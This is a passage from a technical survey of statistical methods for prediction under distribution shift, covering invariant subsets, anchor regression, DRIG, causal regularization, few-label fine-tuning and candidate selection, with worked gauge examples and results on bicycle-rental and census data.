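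This result depends on having few sources. Pooled least squares minimizes the average risk over the sources. If there are many sources and the target comes from the same population, it also has the lowest average target risk of any linear predictor.

### Invariant subsets and causes on particular targets

A predictor with the lowest worst-case risk can perform far worse than the best predictor for the target that actually occurs. The table gives risks for the gauges when the sources differ only by shocks to the first gauge, so both {X2} and the empty set are invariant subsets. The source fit comes from the undisturbed source.

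| Predictor | No shock | Variance 1 on X1 | Variance 10 on X1 | Variance 10 on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source fit (1/3, 1/3) | 0.333 | 0.444 | 1.444 | 1.444 |
| Regression on {X2} | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.000 |
| Causes only (constant) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Target optimum | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

The source fit beats regression on {X2} until the shock on the first gauge reaches a variance of 1.5. Magliacane and colleagues describe this as a choice between two kinds of bias. Using all the covariates risks transfer bias, because the regression on them may have changed, while using a subset causes incomplete-information bias, because it ignores useful measurements. In this example, at a shock variance of 1, transfer bias produces an excess risk of 0.044 and incomplete-information bias produces 0.100.

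The larger invariant subset, {X2}, has half the risk of the set of causes, which is empty in this model. Effects of Y can be excellent predictors, and there is no reason to discard those that no intervention disturbs. According to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the smallest invariant subset with the best predictions contains all the direct causes of Y and may also contain direct effects of Y and other causes of those effects. Invariant causal prediction would return the intersection of {X2} and the empty set, which is empty, and so would predict a constant.

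The last column shows the danger of including effects of Y among the predictors. If the target disturbs the second gauge, which was stable in every source, the regression on {X2} has three times the risk of a constant prediction. The set of causes of Y is invariant under any intervention that does not act directly on Y. A larger invariant subset is safe only if the target intervention does not disturb the effects of Y in that subset.

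### Anchor regression

Bounded shifts allow a compromise between the source fit and full invariance. Ridge regression is already an example. Suppose that each covariate in the target has an additional measurement error with variance at most γ, and that these errors are independent of everything else. The worst-case risk of a slope β is then

E_s[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ Σ_k β_k²

which is the ridge criterion. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use this known result to introduce a method that takes the directions of the shifts from the data. It needs an anchor A, a variable that influences the system from outside, such as the hospital or the year in which the analyst collected a record. With all variables centred, the method minimizes

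E[((I − P_A)(Y − βᵀX))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − βᵀX))²]

where P_A replaces a variable by its best linear prediction from the anchor, and I leaves it unchanged. If the anchor is the source label, the second term is γ times the variance of the average residual between sources, and the first is the variance of the residuals within sources.

At γ = 0, the method fits only the variation within sources. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, which gives pooled least squares. As γ goes to infinity, the method makes the average residuals as equal as possible across sources and becomes two-stage least squares with the anchor as instrument. That limit gives the causal coefficients if the anchor is a valid instrument that shifts the covariates in enough directions. The protection against shifts does not require a valid instrument, so the anchor may also affect Y or its hidden causes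 directly.

Take two equally large sources from the one-covariate example that differ only by a constant, so that X has mean −1 in one and 1 in the other, with variance 2 in both. The anchor slope is

1 + 1/(2 + γ)

The coefficient is 1.5 at γ = 0 and 4/3 at γ = 1, and it approaches 1, the causal coefficient, as γ grows. For each γ, it minimizes the worst-case risk over constant shifts of up to √γ in either direction, so γ = 4 covers shifts up to twice as large as those in the sources.

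Anchor regression detects differences between sources only through their means. In the original version of the example, the sources have equal means but variances of 2 and 4. The average residual is then zero in both sources for every slope, so the penalty is always zero. With equally large sources, the method returns the pooled slope of 4/3 for any γ.

### Distributional robustness via invariant gradients

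Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the idea to variances with distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). The method needs a reference source 0 whose second-moment matrix for X and Y together is the smallest, in the sense that subtracting it from any other source's matrix leaves a positive semidefinite matrix. Write R_e(β) for the risk in source e, and let w_e be nonnegative weights that sum to 1. DRIG minimizes

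R₀(β) + γ Σ_e w_e [R_e(β) − R₀(β)]

(Shen and colleagues use the smallest source risk in place of R₀. The two are equal under their assumption about the reference source.) The name comes from the limit of large γ, where the weighted average of the sources' risk gradients must equal the gradient in the reference source.

To describe what DRIG protects against, collect all the noise and interventions in the equations of X and Y into one vector v, and let S_e be its second-moment matrix in source e. DRIG minimizes the worst risk over all targets with the same structural coefficients and

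E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S₀ + γ Σ_e w_e (S_e − S₀)

where A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. The reason is short. For any slope, the prediction error is a linear combination cᵀv of the noise terms, so its risk is cᵀE[vvᵀ]c. This cannot exceed its value at the upper bound, and a target exactly at the bound attains it. The value at the bound is the DRIG objective.

DRIG is least squares on the reference source at γ = 0, and least squares on the sources pooled in proportion to their weights at γ = 1. With two sources, it approaches the causal Dantzig estimate as γ goes to infinity. If many slopes satisfy the causal Dantzig equations, the limit is the one with the lowest risk in the reference source. When shocks hit only the first gauge, the causal Dantzig solutions are (0, w) for any w, and DRIG approaches (0, 1/2), which is the regression on the invariant subset {X2}.

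For anchor regression with the same weights and a discrete anchor, Shen and colleagues give the corresponding bound as

E[vvᵀ] ⪯ Σ_e w_e (S_e + (γ − 1)μ_eμ_eᵀ)

where μ_e is the mean of v in source e. Here γ multiplies only the means. When the sources differ only by mean shifts from a reference with mean zero, the two methods coincide. When variances differ as well, DRIG also protects against stronger shocks of that kind. Shen and colleagues make a similar comparison with minimizing the largest source risk. If one source has the strongest shocks in every direction, that approach protects only against shocks up to that strength.

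DRIG's guarantee does not require a constant residual covariance. Suppose the second source differs from the first because the variance of the hidden cause H rose from 1 to 3, the case in which causal Dantzig wrongly estimates an effect of 2. With all the weight on the second source and γ = 4, DRIG gives a slope of 1.9. If the variance of H rises to 9 in the target, this slope is optimal, with a risk of 1.9, while the true causal coefficient has a risk of 10. But if an ordinary shock causes the same rise in the variance of X, the slope's risk is 8.3, as calculated earlier. DRIG protects against larger versions of the shifts in the sources, but not necessarily against different shifts.

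### What γ says about the target covariance

Shen and colleagues note that DRIG gives the best linear predictor for a target whose noise lies exactly on the bound. When shocks reach only the covariates, this becomes a statement about Σ_t. Take a reference source 0 and one other source 1, put all the weight on source 1, and centre the variables. The covariance of X with Y in source e is Σ_eω + K, so apart from terms without β the objective is

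−2βᵀ(Σ_γω + K) + βᵀΣ_γβ, with Σ_γ = Σ₀ + γ(Σ₁ − Σ₀)

K appears unchanged because it enters with total weight (1 − γ) + γ = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β_γ = ω + Σ_γ⁻¹K

This is the formula for the target optimum with Σ_γ in place of Σ_t. To choose γ is therefore to guess the target covariance. In the one-covariate example with source variances 2 and 4, the guesses are

| γ | Target variance it assumes | Slope |
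|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.1 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 1 |

With γ = 4, DRIG gives the slope 1.1, which is the target optimum at variance 10. The γ needed for a given slope depends on the weights. Shen and colleagues recommend equal weights when the analyst knows nothing about the target. The reference source then gets half the weight but adds nothing to the penalty, so producing the same slope requires γ = 8.

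A wrong guess costs as much as using the fit from a source with the assumed variance. If the analyst assumes v_g and the target variance is v, the excess target risk is

K²v(1/v_g − 1/v)²

Guessing twice the true variance raises the target risk by K²/(4v) above its minimum, while guessing half the true variance raises it by K²/v, four times as much. An infinite guess, which gives the causal coefficient, also raises it by only K²/v. When unsure, an analyst in this model should therefore err on the high side. As with a source fit, a finite guess is better than the causal coefficient until the target variance reaches 2v_g.

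With several covariates, varying a single γ gives only the matrices on the line from Σ₀ through Σ₁. If the sources contain shocks to the first gauge but the target has a shock to the second, raising γ makes the predictor rely more on the second gauge, which is the one that fails in the target. Using several sources with separate weights allows a wider range of guesses for the target matrix.

### Causal regularization without a reference source

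The reference source is a demanding assumption, because often neither of two sources is less disturbed than the other in every direction. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* drops it. For two sources, let G₊ and Z₊ be the sums of their second moments E[XXᵀ] and E[XY], and let G_Δ and Z_Δ be the differences. Let β* be a solution of G_Δβ = Z_Δ, the causal Dantzig equation. The estimator minimizes

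½[R₁(β) + R₂(β)] + (γ/2)(β − β*)ᵀG_Δ⁺(β − β*)

where G_Δ⁺ is G_Δ with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value, so that opposite changes in variance cannot cancel. The solution has the closed form

β_γ = (G₊ + γG_Δ⁺)⁻¹(Z₊ + γG_Δ⁺β*)

At γ = 0 this is least squares with both sources weighted equally. As γ grows, it approaches a causal Dantzig solution, which equals the causal coefficients if K is constant and G_Δ is invertible.

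Suppose one source has a shock of variance 1 on the first gauge and the other has a shock of the same variance on the second. Neither can serve as a reference source. The estimator gives both gauges the weight 2/(7 + γ), which is 2/7 for γ = 0 and 1/4 for γ = 1. The weight 1/4 is optimal for a target where both gauges have such a shock at once, which happened in neither source.

The objective again equals a worst-case risk, taken over all distributions of X and Y whose second-moment matrix is bounded by the average of the two source matrices plus γ/2 times a matrix built from G_Δ⁺ and β*. This guarantee requires only finite second moments, so the relation between X and Y may be nonlinear or differ between the sources.

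The guarantee can exclude one of the analyst's own sources, however large γ is. At β*, the penalty is zero, so the guaranteed worst-case risk is the average of the two source risks. If Y is harder to predict in one source at β*, the risk in that source exceeds the average. This happens in the paper's first example, which adds a random shock to Y in the second source. When shocks reach only the covariates, the two risks are equal at the causal coefficients, so neither exceeds the average.

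In the paper, γ is chosen by cross-validation. The records of both sources are split into folds, the estimator is fitted for each candidate γ on all but one fold, and the penalty term is computed on the fold left out. The γ with the lowest average penalty is then used to refit the estimator on all the records. With exact moments, this criterion would always select the largest γ, since a larger γ brings the estimate closer to β*. In two of the paper's simulations, it selects the largest candidate, 30. Selecting a smaller γ mainly reflects sampling error in β*. Cross-validation can therefore limit the noise in the estimate, but it does not measure how strong the target shift will be.

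In the one-covariate example, the estimator reaches a slope of 1.1 at γ = 7, while DRIG reaches it at γ = 4 or 8, depending on its weights. Values of γ from different methods are comparable only after the analyst translates each into the target covariance it implies.

The paper also compares its estimator with anchor regression when X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and each source has a shock to a different covariate. As γ grows, causal regularization approaches the causal coefficients (1, 0). Anchor regression does not, because using a label for the two sources as the anchor only requires their average residuals to agree, which gives one equation for two coefficients.

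### The price of protection

Rothenhäusler and colleagues object to exact invariance because real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and protecting against shifts of any size reduces accuracy on ordinary targets. A moderate γ makes this loss smaller but doesn't eliminate it. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* found that, with its full training sample, pooled least squares had the lower error in 75.3% of 417 unseen environments.

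The usual reply is that the protection works like insurance. In the example, if the target is like the first source, the slope of 1.1 has a risk of 1.82, compared with 1.50 for that source's own fit. If the target variance is 10, the slope of 1.1 has a risk of 1.90, compared with 3.50 for the source fit. Using the slope of 1.1 therefore raises the risk by 0.32 in the first case and lowers it by 1.60 in the second, so it has the lower expected risk across these two cases if the chance of the large shift is greater than one in six. The analyst can also guard only against shifts in covariates that are likely to change, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest.

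An analyst who can state such a probability should use neither slope. For additive shocks on centred covariates, the risk of any fixed slope is linear in Σ_t. Its average over possible targets is therefore its risk at the average covariance, and the best slope is

ω + (E[Σ_t])⁻¹K

At a chance of one in six, the expected variance is 10/3 and the best slope is 1.3. Its expected risk is 1.70, compared with 1.83 for each of the other two slopes. DRIG gives this slope at γ = 2/3, which protects even less than least squares on the second source. The slope's risk at variance 10 is 2.30, so an analyst who must guarantee a risk below 2 at that variance would still choose 1.1 and accept the higher expected risk.

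## What unlabelled target data cannot settle, and what a few labels add

The target-covariance plug-in estimates the best slope without target outcomes, provided the intervention does not reach Y. Unlabelled data cannot show whether this condition holds. If it fails, the plug-in can do much worse than the uncorrected source fit.

### One covariance matrix, two best slopes

In the earlier gauge example, a shock along (3, 1) disturbed the two readings without touching Y and gave the target covariance matrix [[20, 7], [7, 4]]. A different shock gives the same matrix. Let Z have mean zero and variance 8, and let it enter the equation of the first gauge with weight 1 and the equation of Y with weight 1/2:

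Y = ε_Y + Z/2

X1 = Y + e1 + Z

X2 = Y + e2

Both gauges measure Y, so Z moves the first reading by 3Z/2 and the second by Z/2. This adds 18 to the variance of X1, 2 to the variance of X2 and 6 to their covariance, exactly as before. Only the moments that involve Y differ. The variance of Y rises from 1 to 3, and its covariances with the gauges rise from (1, 1) to (7, 3). The target optimum is therefore Σ_t⁻¹(7, 3) = (7/31, 11/31).

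| Predictor | Slope | Target risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0, 0) | 3.000 |
| Covariance matching | (−1/7, 3/7) | 2.714 |
| Plug-in | (−3/31, 13/31) | 2.161 |
| Source fit | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.556 |
| Target optimum | (7/31, 11/31) | 0.355 |

When the shock did not affect Y, the plug-in was optimal and the source fit was the worst of the three estimators, with a risk of 3.889. Now that it does, the source fit is by far the best. The covariance-matching prediction does not change with Z, but Y moves by Z/2, which has variance 2, so that estimator's risk is exactly 2 higher than before. The source fit's prediction moves by 2Z/3, close to the movement in Y.

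If all the variables are Gaussian, the covariates have the same distribution in both targets, so any rule that uses only source data and target covariates must return the same slope for both. The two optimal slopes differ by (10/31, −2/31). By the excess-risk formula, any single slope therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.452 in one of the targets. The slope halfway between them, (2/31, 12/31), attains this bound, with risks of 1.129 and 0.806. A random shock thus creates the same kind of ambiguity in the slope that a constant shift in Y created in the intercept.

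### When covariates determine the best predictor

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give a general condition under which this ambiguity does not arise. In their linear causal models, each environment shifts the means of some covariates or adds independent noise to them, and the equation for Y stays the same. The covariates include unobserved causes of Y. In environment e, a predictor with slope β and intercept β₀ has risk

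Var_e(Y) − 2βᵀc_e + βᵀΣ_eβ + (E_e[Y] − β₀ − βᵀμ_e)²

The first term is the same for every predictor. Unlabelled data supply Σ_e and μ_e, but not c_e or E_e[Y]. Zuo and Wang prove that the covariate means and covariances nevertheless determine which of several linear predictors is best if two conditions hold:

- Whenever two ways of shifting means have the same effect on the means of the observed covariates, they have the same effect on the mean of Y.
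- Whenever two ways of adding noise have the same effect on Σ_e, they have the same effect on c_e.

The reason for the second condition is visible in the formulas. Suppose that variable k receives noise of variance w_k and has total effects t_k on the observed covariates and s_k on Y. Then

Σ_e = Σ₀ + Σ_k w_k t_k t_kᵀ

c_e = c₀ + Σ_k w_k s_k t_k

The covariance matrix of the covariates contains t_k but not s_k. In the gauge example, both shocks have t = (3, 1), in units of Z/2, but s is 0 for one and 1 for the other.

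Their own counterexample involves a hidden cause. Y has an unobserved cause C1 and an observed cause C2, and a third variable X acts as a proxy for C1, meaning that it carries indirect information about it:

Y = C1 + C2 + ε_Y

X = C1 − C2 + ε_X

C1, C2 and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The analyst has two regressions from an undisturbed source, one on C2 alone and one on C2 and X, and must choose between them for each target. Suppose the target adds noise of variance 6 to either C1 or X. In both cases, the variance of X rises from 3 to 9 and nothing else about the observed covariates changes.

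| Extra noise on | Risk using C2 | Risk using C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C1 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| X | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Noise on C1 makes the proxy more useful, because more of its variation now comes from a cause of Y, but noise on X makes the proxy harmful. No rule based on unlabelled covariates can choose correctly in both cases.

When the shifts do leave distinguishable traces, labelled sources can show which trace calls for which predictor. Zuo and Wang fit one regression per candidate set of covariates on the pooled sources. They then learn a rule that maps summaries of an environment's covariates, such as variances and correlations, to the regression to use there. With m source environments and n records in each, the expected risk of the learned rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class they search by at most

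4r_m + 2B√(log(1/δ)/(2m)) + 2a_n + ε_opt

with probability at least 1 − δ. B is the largest possible squared error, r_m measures the complexity of the class, a_n is the error in estimating each environment's risks, and ε_opt is the shortfall of the numerical search. For simple classes, r_m shrinks as the number of environments grows. The theorem assumes that the target comes from the same population of environments as the sources.

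The bound's benchmark is the best rule that uses only covariates, and that rule may be poor. If half the environments in the example have extra noise on C1 and half on X, the best such rule always keeps X and has an average risk of 3. Knowing which variable was disturbed would lower the average to 2.5, and more source environments cannot close this gap.

### How much the labels have to settle

Although unlabelled covariates do not determine the best slope, they can narrow the possibilities considerably. Let the target differ from the source by one independent shock z with variance v, which moves the covariates by ℓz and Y by qz, counting direct and indirect effects. Then

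Σ_t = Σ_s + vℓℓᵀ and c_t = c_s + vqℓ

and solving for the target slope gives

β_t = β_s + v(q − ℓᵀβ_s) Σ_t⁻¹ℓ

The term in brackets compares how far the shock moves Y with how far it moves the source fit's prediction. The covariates determine Σ_t and the difference vℓℓᵀ, and therefore the direction Σ_t⁻¹ℓ, so only q remains unknown.

For the gauges, take z = Z/2, so that v = 2 and ℓ = (3, 1). The direction Σ_t⁻¹ℓ is proportional to (5, −1), and the target optimum must lie on the line

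(1/3, 1/3) + s(5, −1), with s = 2(q − 4/3)/31

If the shock does not reach Y, q is 0 and s is −8/93. If it reaches Y as above, q is 1 and s is −2/93. In the causal twin, where the covariates pass the shock on to Y, q is 4/3 and s is 0.

This also gives a rule for choosing between the plug-in and the source fit. The plug-in is optimal at q = 0 and the source fit at q = 4/3. The excess risk of each grows with the squared distance between q and the value where it is optimal, so the source fit is better when q is above 2/3. In general, the source fit beats the plug-in when the shock moves Y in the same direction as the source prediction and by more than half as much.

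The analyst can estimate s directly from labelled target cases by regressing the source fit's errors on the single variable 5X1 − X2. With Gaussian variables, known means and an exactly known line, n labels give an expected excess risk of σ²/(n − 2), where σ² is the risk of the target optimum. Fitting both coefficients from the same labels gives 2σ²/(n − 3). When the shock reaches Y, the fit along the line has lower expected risk than the source fit from four labels onwards, while fitting both coefficients requires at least seven.

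Restricting the fit to one known direction reduces the expected excess risk much more when there are many covariates. With 100 covariates and 201 labels, the expected excess risk is σ² for the unrestricted fit and σ²/199 for the restricted one.

Outside information about Y can replace some of the labels. In the gauge example, the target variance of Y is 1 + 2q². If an analyst knew from a registry that this variance was 3, q would have to be 1 or −1, and a few labels could then determine its sign.

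### Fine-tuning in a few directions

Ha and Chen turn this idea into a theory for anticausal models with many covariates. Their starting point is a limit on what target data can achieve alone. For any estimator that uses only target data, the worst-case expected excess risk is at least a constant times

Var(Y) · min(d/n, 1)

where n is the number of target labels and d the number of covariates. Unlabelled target covariates do not help, because the hard cases in the proof all have the same covariate distribution. Without source data, the analyst therefore needs a number of labels proportional to d.

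Ha and Chen use "fine-tuning" to mean choosing the slope that best fits the target labels while restricting how it may differ from a starting predictor learned without those labels. The restriction depends on what the intervention changes. They work out three cases, each with an intervention of dimension r.

| Intervention | Starting predictor | Allowed correction | Excess risk due to n target labels |
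|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded additive: r shocks reach X and Y | Covariance matching | r known directions | r/n |
| Sparse connectivity: r covariates change their effects on others | Source fit | A few unknown coefficients | r log d / n |
| Anticausal weight: the effects of Y on X change in r directions | CIP | r or r + 1 known directions | r/n |

The last column omits constants and the confidence level, and each method has additional error because its source or unlabelled data is limited. For each case, Ha and Chen also prove that the worst-case expected excess risk is at least a constant times r/n.

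#### Additive shocks that also reach Y

The gauge example belongs to the confounded additive model, with r = 1. Let the columns of V span the directions in which the covariates' covariance matrix has changed. The target optimum differs from the covariance-matching solution only along the columns of Σ_t⁻¹V. In the example, this is the direction (5, −1). The estimator FT-DIP fits the target labels within those directions.

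Apart from logarithms and constants, its excess risk is at most

r/n + d/n_s + d/m_s + d/m_t

where n_s counts labelled source records, and m_s and m_t count unlabelled records from source and target. The large datasets carry the part of the problem that grows with d. The hidden constants grow when the weakest shock is hard to detect.

The source fit differs from the optimum along the same directions, so with exact moments, fine-tuning from it would give the same slope. The starting point matters if the analyst also penalizes distance from it, as Ha and Chen do in their experiments. In the gauge example, the source fit is the better starting point for such a penalty when the shock reaches Y, and covariance matching is better when it does not.

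The lower bound of r/n depends on the possibility that the shocks reach Y. If the analyst knows that the shocks do not reach Y, the plug-in needs no target labels. If they do reach Y, more source data and more target covariates will not correct the plug-in, and its risk in the example would stay at 2.161.

#### Changed links between covariates

In the sparse connectivity model, r covariates change their effects on the other covariates. (The article describes these as changes to arrows pointing at the r covariates, but its equations and simulations change the arrows leaving them.) Suppose the first gauge starts to interfere with the second, so that the target has

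X2 = Y + θX1 + e2

Subtracting θX1 from X2 restores the original second reading, so the best prediction is (X1 + X2 − θX1)/3. The coefficient for the first gauge therefore changes to (1 − θ)/3, while the coefficient for the second gauge stays at 1/3 even though its readings have changed.

The same holds in general for anticausal models with independent noise. The best slope is a constant times (I − Bᵀ)Ω⁻¹b, where Ω is the covariance matrix of the covariates' noise, so changing r columns of B changes at most r coefficients. The analyst does not know which ones, so the estimator FT-OLS-Src fits the target labels while limiting the sum of the absolute changes from the source coefficients. This limit favours solutions in which most coefficients keep their source values. The factor log d comes from having to find which coefficients changed.

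FT-OLS-Src uses no unlabelled target covariates, but it needs a large source sample, on the order of d²/r records. The theorem also sets the limit equal to the true distance between the target optimum and the estimated source slope, whereas an analyst has to choose the limit by validation.

#### Changed effects of Y

In the anticausal weight model, the covariates respond differently to Y in different domains. FT-CIP needs several sources whose differences in b span the difference between the target and the first source. The conditional invariance penalty then finds the combinations of covariates that respond to Y in the same way in every domain, and FT-CIP uses target labels to adjust the remaining directions. There are r of these directions if the analyst has unlabelled target covariates, and r + 1 if the method has to use the source covariance matrix instead.

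Unlabelled covariates can do more than remove one direction. Suppose the sensitivity of the first gauge changes, so that it reads aY + e1. The covariance between the two gauges is then a, so the analyst can estimate a without labels and compute the target optimum, (a, 1)/(a² + 2). The covariance is enough because the model keeps the variance of Y, the noise variances and the second gauge unchanged. The lower bound of r/n for this model therefore applies only to estimators that do not use unlabelled target covariates.

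### When the type of shift is unknown

Each of these estimators suits one kind of intervention. For analysts who do not know which kind they face, Ha and Chen propose multi-adaptive-start fine-tuning (MASFT). It sets aside some target labels for validation, uses the rest to fine-tune several starting predictors, and keeps the result with the lowest validation error. With M sources there are 2M + 1 candidates: one FT-DIP and one FT-OLS-Src estimate for each source, and one FT-CIP estimate from all sources together.

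If at least one candidate matches the true intervention, the excess risk is at most that candidate's own bound plus a constant times

√(log(M/δ) / n_val)

where n_val is the number of validation labels and δ sets the permitted probability of failure. The cost of trying more starts is small. Going from four sources to forty raises the number of candidates from 9 to 81 but multiplies this term by less than 1.5.

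The square root in the validation term is a more serious drawback. With r = 5 and 100 labels for fine-tuning, r/n is 0.05. Ignoring constants, the validation term falls to 0.05 only when n_val reaches 400 times the logarithm. Taken at face value, the bound implies that choosing the method can require more labels than fitting it.

### Target-risk margins

Kostin and colleagues study this selection problem. Their candidates are regressions on different subsets of the covariates, all fitted on source data, and they use target labels to choose or combine these regressions. Causal knowledge determines which subsets to include. If the analyst knows the causal graph and which covariates shift, and there is no hidden confounding, the only subset needed is the one with all covariates except the shifted direct effects of Y and their descendants. With less knowledge, more subsets are needed. With hidden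 confounding, there can be as many as 2^(d/4) subsets even when the graph is known. The full source fit is always a candidate too.

In their example, X1 and X2 are causes of Y, and X3 and X4 are effects:

Y = X1 + X2 + U_Y

X3 = Y + U3

X4 = Y + U4

All noise terms have variance 1. In the target, a constant t enters the equations of X1, X2 and X3. For any t, the regression on the two causes has a target risk of 1, and the regression on X1, X2 and X4 has a target risk of 1/2. The full source fit has a target risk of 1/3 + t²/9, so it is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.22. Beyond that, the regression that omits X3 is better.

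A candidate's target-risk margin is its target risk minus that of the best candidate. At t = 3, the full fit has a margin of 5/6. At t = 1, the regression without X3 has a margin of only 1/18, so the better choice is harder to identify, but a wrong choice adds less target risk.

The procedure of Kostin and colleagues splits the target labels in two:

1. On the first half, fit an ordinary regression. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than its own sampling error, which is of order d/n in mean square. If none survives, use the target regression.
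2. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average. Discard those whose predictions lie further from the average than about log(N)/n in mean square, where N is the number of survivors. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

The first step protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse with source data than without it. If the source is large and the best candidate is close to the target optimum, margins above a constant times

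log(N)/n

are enough for the procedure to match the best candidate. Its excess risk is then no larger than that candidate's, and also never larger than the usual d/n rate of a target-only regression.

The guarantee requires at least on the order of d log d target labels, whatever the margins. Fine-tuning in r directions can work with fewer labels than covariates, so "a few labels" means something different in each result.

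In *Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model*, Chen and Mukherjee (2026) obtain similar protection without a causal graph. They assume that the coefficients vary smoothly with an observed feature of the domain, such as the calendar year. They estimate the target coefficients from sources with similar values of that feature, then correct the estimate using ridge regression on the target labels. The worst-case error of the corrected estimate is never of a larger order than that of a target-only fit.

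### Why plain validation can need larger margins

The obvious alternative is to compute each candidate's error on the target labels and pick the candidate with the lowest error. The general guarantee for this method has an error of order √(log N / n), so the method may need margins of that size. With 100 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, the required margin is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The slow rate comes from candidates that make very different predictions but have almost the same risk. In the undisturbed gauge model, X1/2 and X2/2 both have a risk of 1/2. Their errors differ greatly from case to case, so the difference between their average errors is noisy, and a small true difference in risk is hard to detect. Averaging the two predictions avoids the choice and gives a risk of 3/8, lower than either. For any two predictors f and g,

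R((f + g)/2) = ½R(f) + ½R(g) − ¼E[(f − g)²]

so the average gains most where selection is hardest. This is why combining the candidates first can achieve the faster rate.

The advantage is less clear when one candidate is nearly optimal, as the favourable results of Kostin and colleagues assume. Another candidate with a small margin must then make similar predictions, so the noise in comparing the two shrinks with the margin. For bounded variables, a standard variance argument also gives plain selection a threshold of order log(N)/n. The same reasoning suggests that the square root in the MASFT bound is pessimistic, since that bound also assumes a candidate close to the optimum.

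### Too few labels for the margin

Below the threshold, causal knowledge cannot reliably help. Kostin and colleagues prove this for two candidates whose risks differ by at most Δ, even with unlimited source data. If n is at most a small constant divided by Δ, then for every method that must return one of the two candidates, there is a problem on which it returns the worse one with at least some fixed probability. Allowing a method to return any predictor does not improve the order of magnitude, because there is still a problem on which its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with fixed probability.

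Two targets whose optimal predictions differ by Δ in mean square are hard to tell apart until the number of labels is comparable to the noise variance divided by Δ. For the two versions of the (3, 1) shock, the optimal predictions differ by 1.81 in mean square and have risks of 0.677 and 0.355, so a handful of labels would usually separate them. The proof for two candidates does not show whether the factor log N is necessary for longer lists.

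In linear models without hidden confounding, suppose additive shocks of strength t do not affect Y's equation. Invariant subsets then keep their source risk, while the risk of almost every other subset grows in proportion to t², so stronger shifts widen the margin between them. Once the minimum number of labels is available, on the order of log(N)/t² labels are enough to eliminate the unstable candidates.

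A few target labels can help when the list of candidate subsets includes unstable ones. Suppose the sources in the example differ only in the mean of X1. Invariance tests then accept all eight subsets that contain X1. Invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, X1 alone, whose target risk grows without limit as t increases. When t is large, a few target labels rule out that subset and the other unstable ones. They may not separate the two stable subsets, whose risks stay at 1 and 1/2 for every t.

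Selecting a single candidate predictor, rather than combining several, also cannot improve on the best candidate. In the example, the shift is constant, so the full source slope remains optimal and only the intercept is wrong, by t/3. Estimating this intercept error from the average prediction error on n target labels gives an expected risk of (1/3)(1 + 1/n). With three labels, the expected risk is 0.444, compared with 0.5 for the best invariant subset, however large the shift. This correction requires knowing that the shift is constant, whereas the invariant subset remains valid if the shocks to X1, X2 and X3 are random.

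## How the estimators perform on simulated and real data

The theorems establish which estimator is best for a given kind of shift. Simulations can test the estimators under that shift or a deliberately different one, and real data can be used to check how closely the assumptions hold. In most of the experiments below, at least one method beat the plain source fit, but the size of the gain often depends on the baseline.

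### Adapting to each environment's covariates

Zuo and Wang tested their method, which uses unlabelled covariates to choose among regressions, on two datasets. The first contains 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The regressions predict a transformed rental count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and each of 730 days is an environment. The second contains US census records, with 590 covariate columns for predicting log income and 51 states and territories as environments. For both datasets, they held out a fifth of the environments at a time and averaged the squared error over the held-out environments.

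| Method | Bicycle rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all covariates | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not run |
| Covariates chosen for each environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Coefficients that vary with the covariate distribution | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Choosing covariates lowered the error on bicycle rentals by 3.7% compared with least squares, and letting all the coefficients vary lowered it by 13.4%. On the income data, the gains were about half a percent or less, small compared with the variation between folds. Invariant causal prediction found no useful invariant subset of the weather covariates and predicted a constant. Cross-validation set the protection parameter of anchor regression to 1 in every fold of the rental data, which reduces the method to pooled least squares.

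The kind of shift between days or states is unknown, so these results do not confirm a particular causal model. They do show that a learned rule for how coefficients change can fail badly when the target is far from the training data. When Zuo and Wang described each state by a fixed set of covariate summaries instead of a learned one, the average error of the flexible regression rose to 1.179. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summaries lay far outside the range of the training states. The flexible regression's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares. The adapted slope ω + Σ_t⁻¹K also varies with the covariate distribution, but the causal model fixes the form of that variation, so the slope can extrapolate correctly if the model is right.

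Their simulations show the same trade-off. They use the earlier example in which X is a proxy for an unobserved cause of Y, with shifts whose effects on the covariates indicate which regression is better. For example, with regressions from an undisturbed source, dropping X is better once its variance exceeds that of the observed cause by more than 4. The selection method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the flexible regression. With eight irrelevant covariates added, the errors were 2.15 and 3.02. With no perturbations in the training environments, they were 2.42 and 3.45.

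### Candidate subsets and a handful of labels

Kostin and colleagues simulated their four-covariate example with 1,000 source records and only four or eight target labels. Their procedure followed the full source fit when the shift was small and the best invariant subset when it was large, as their theory predicts. At intermediate shifts, four labels were too few to eliminate the unstable regressions. The procedure's error rose above that of the best invariant subset, and rose further with a longer list of candidates. This problem was much less severe with eight labels.

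Kostin and colleagues also used the light tunnel and measurements of gene activity in single cells. In the gene experiment, they predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others, using one source without interventions and three with them. Unmeasured variables heavily confound this system, and no subset of the nine genes passed the invariance tests. Causal knowledge therefore didn't narrow the candidates, so they ran their procedure on all 512 subsets and used only the target labels to choose among them. They report that the real-data experiments support their theory.

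### Re-estimating a known causal network

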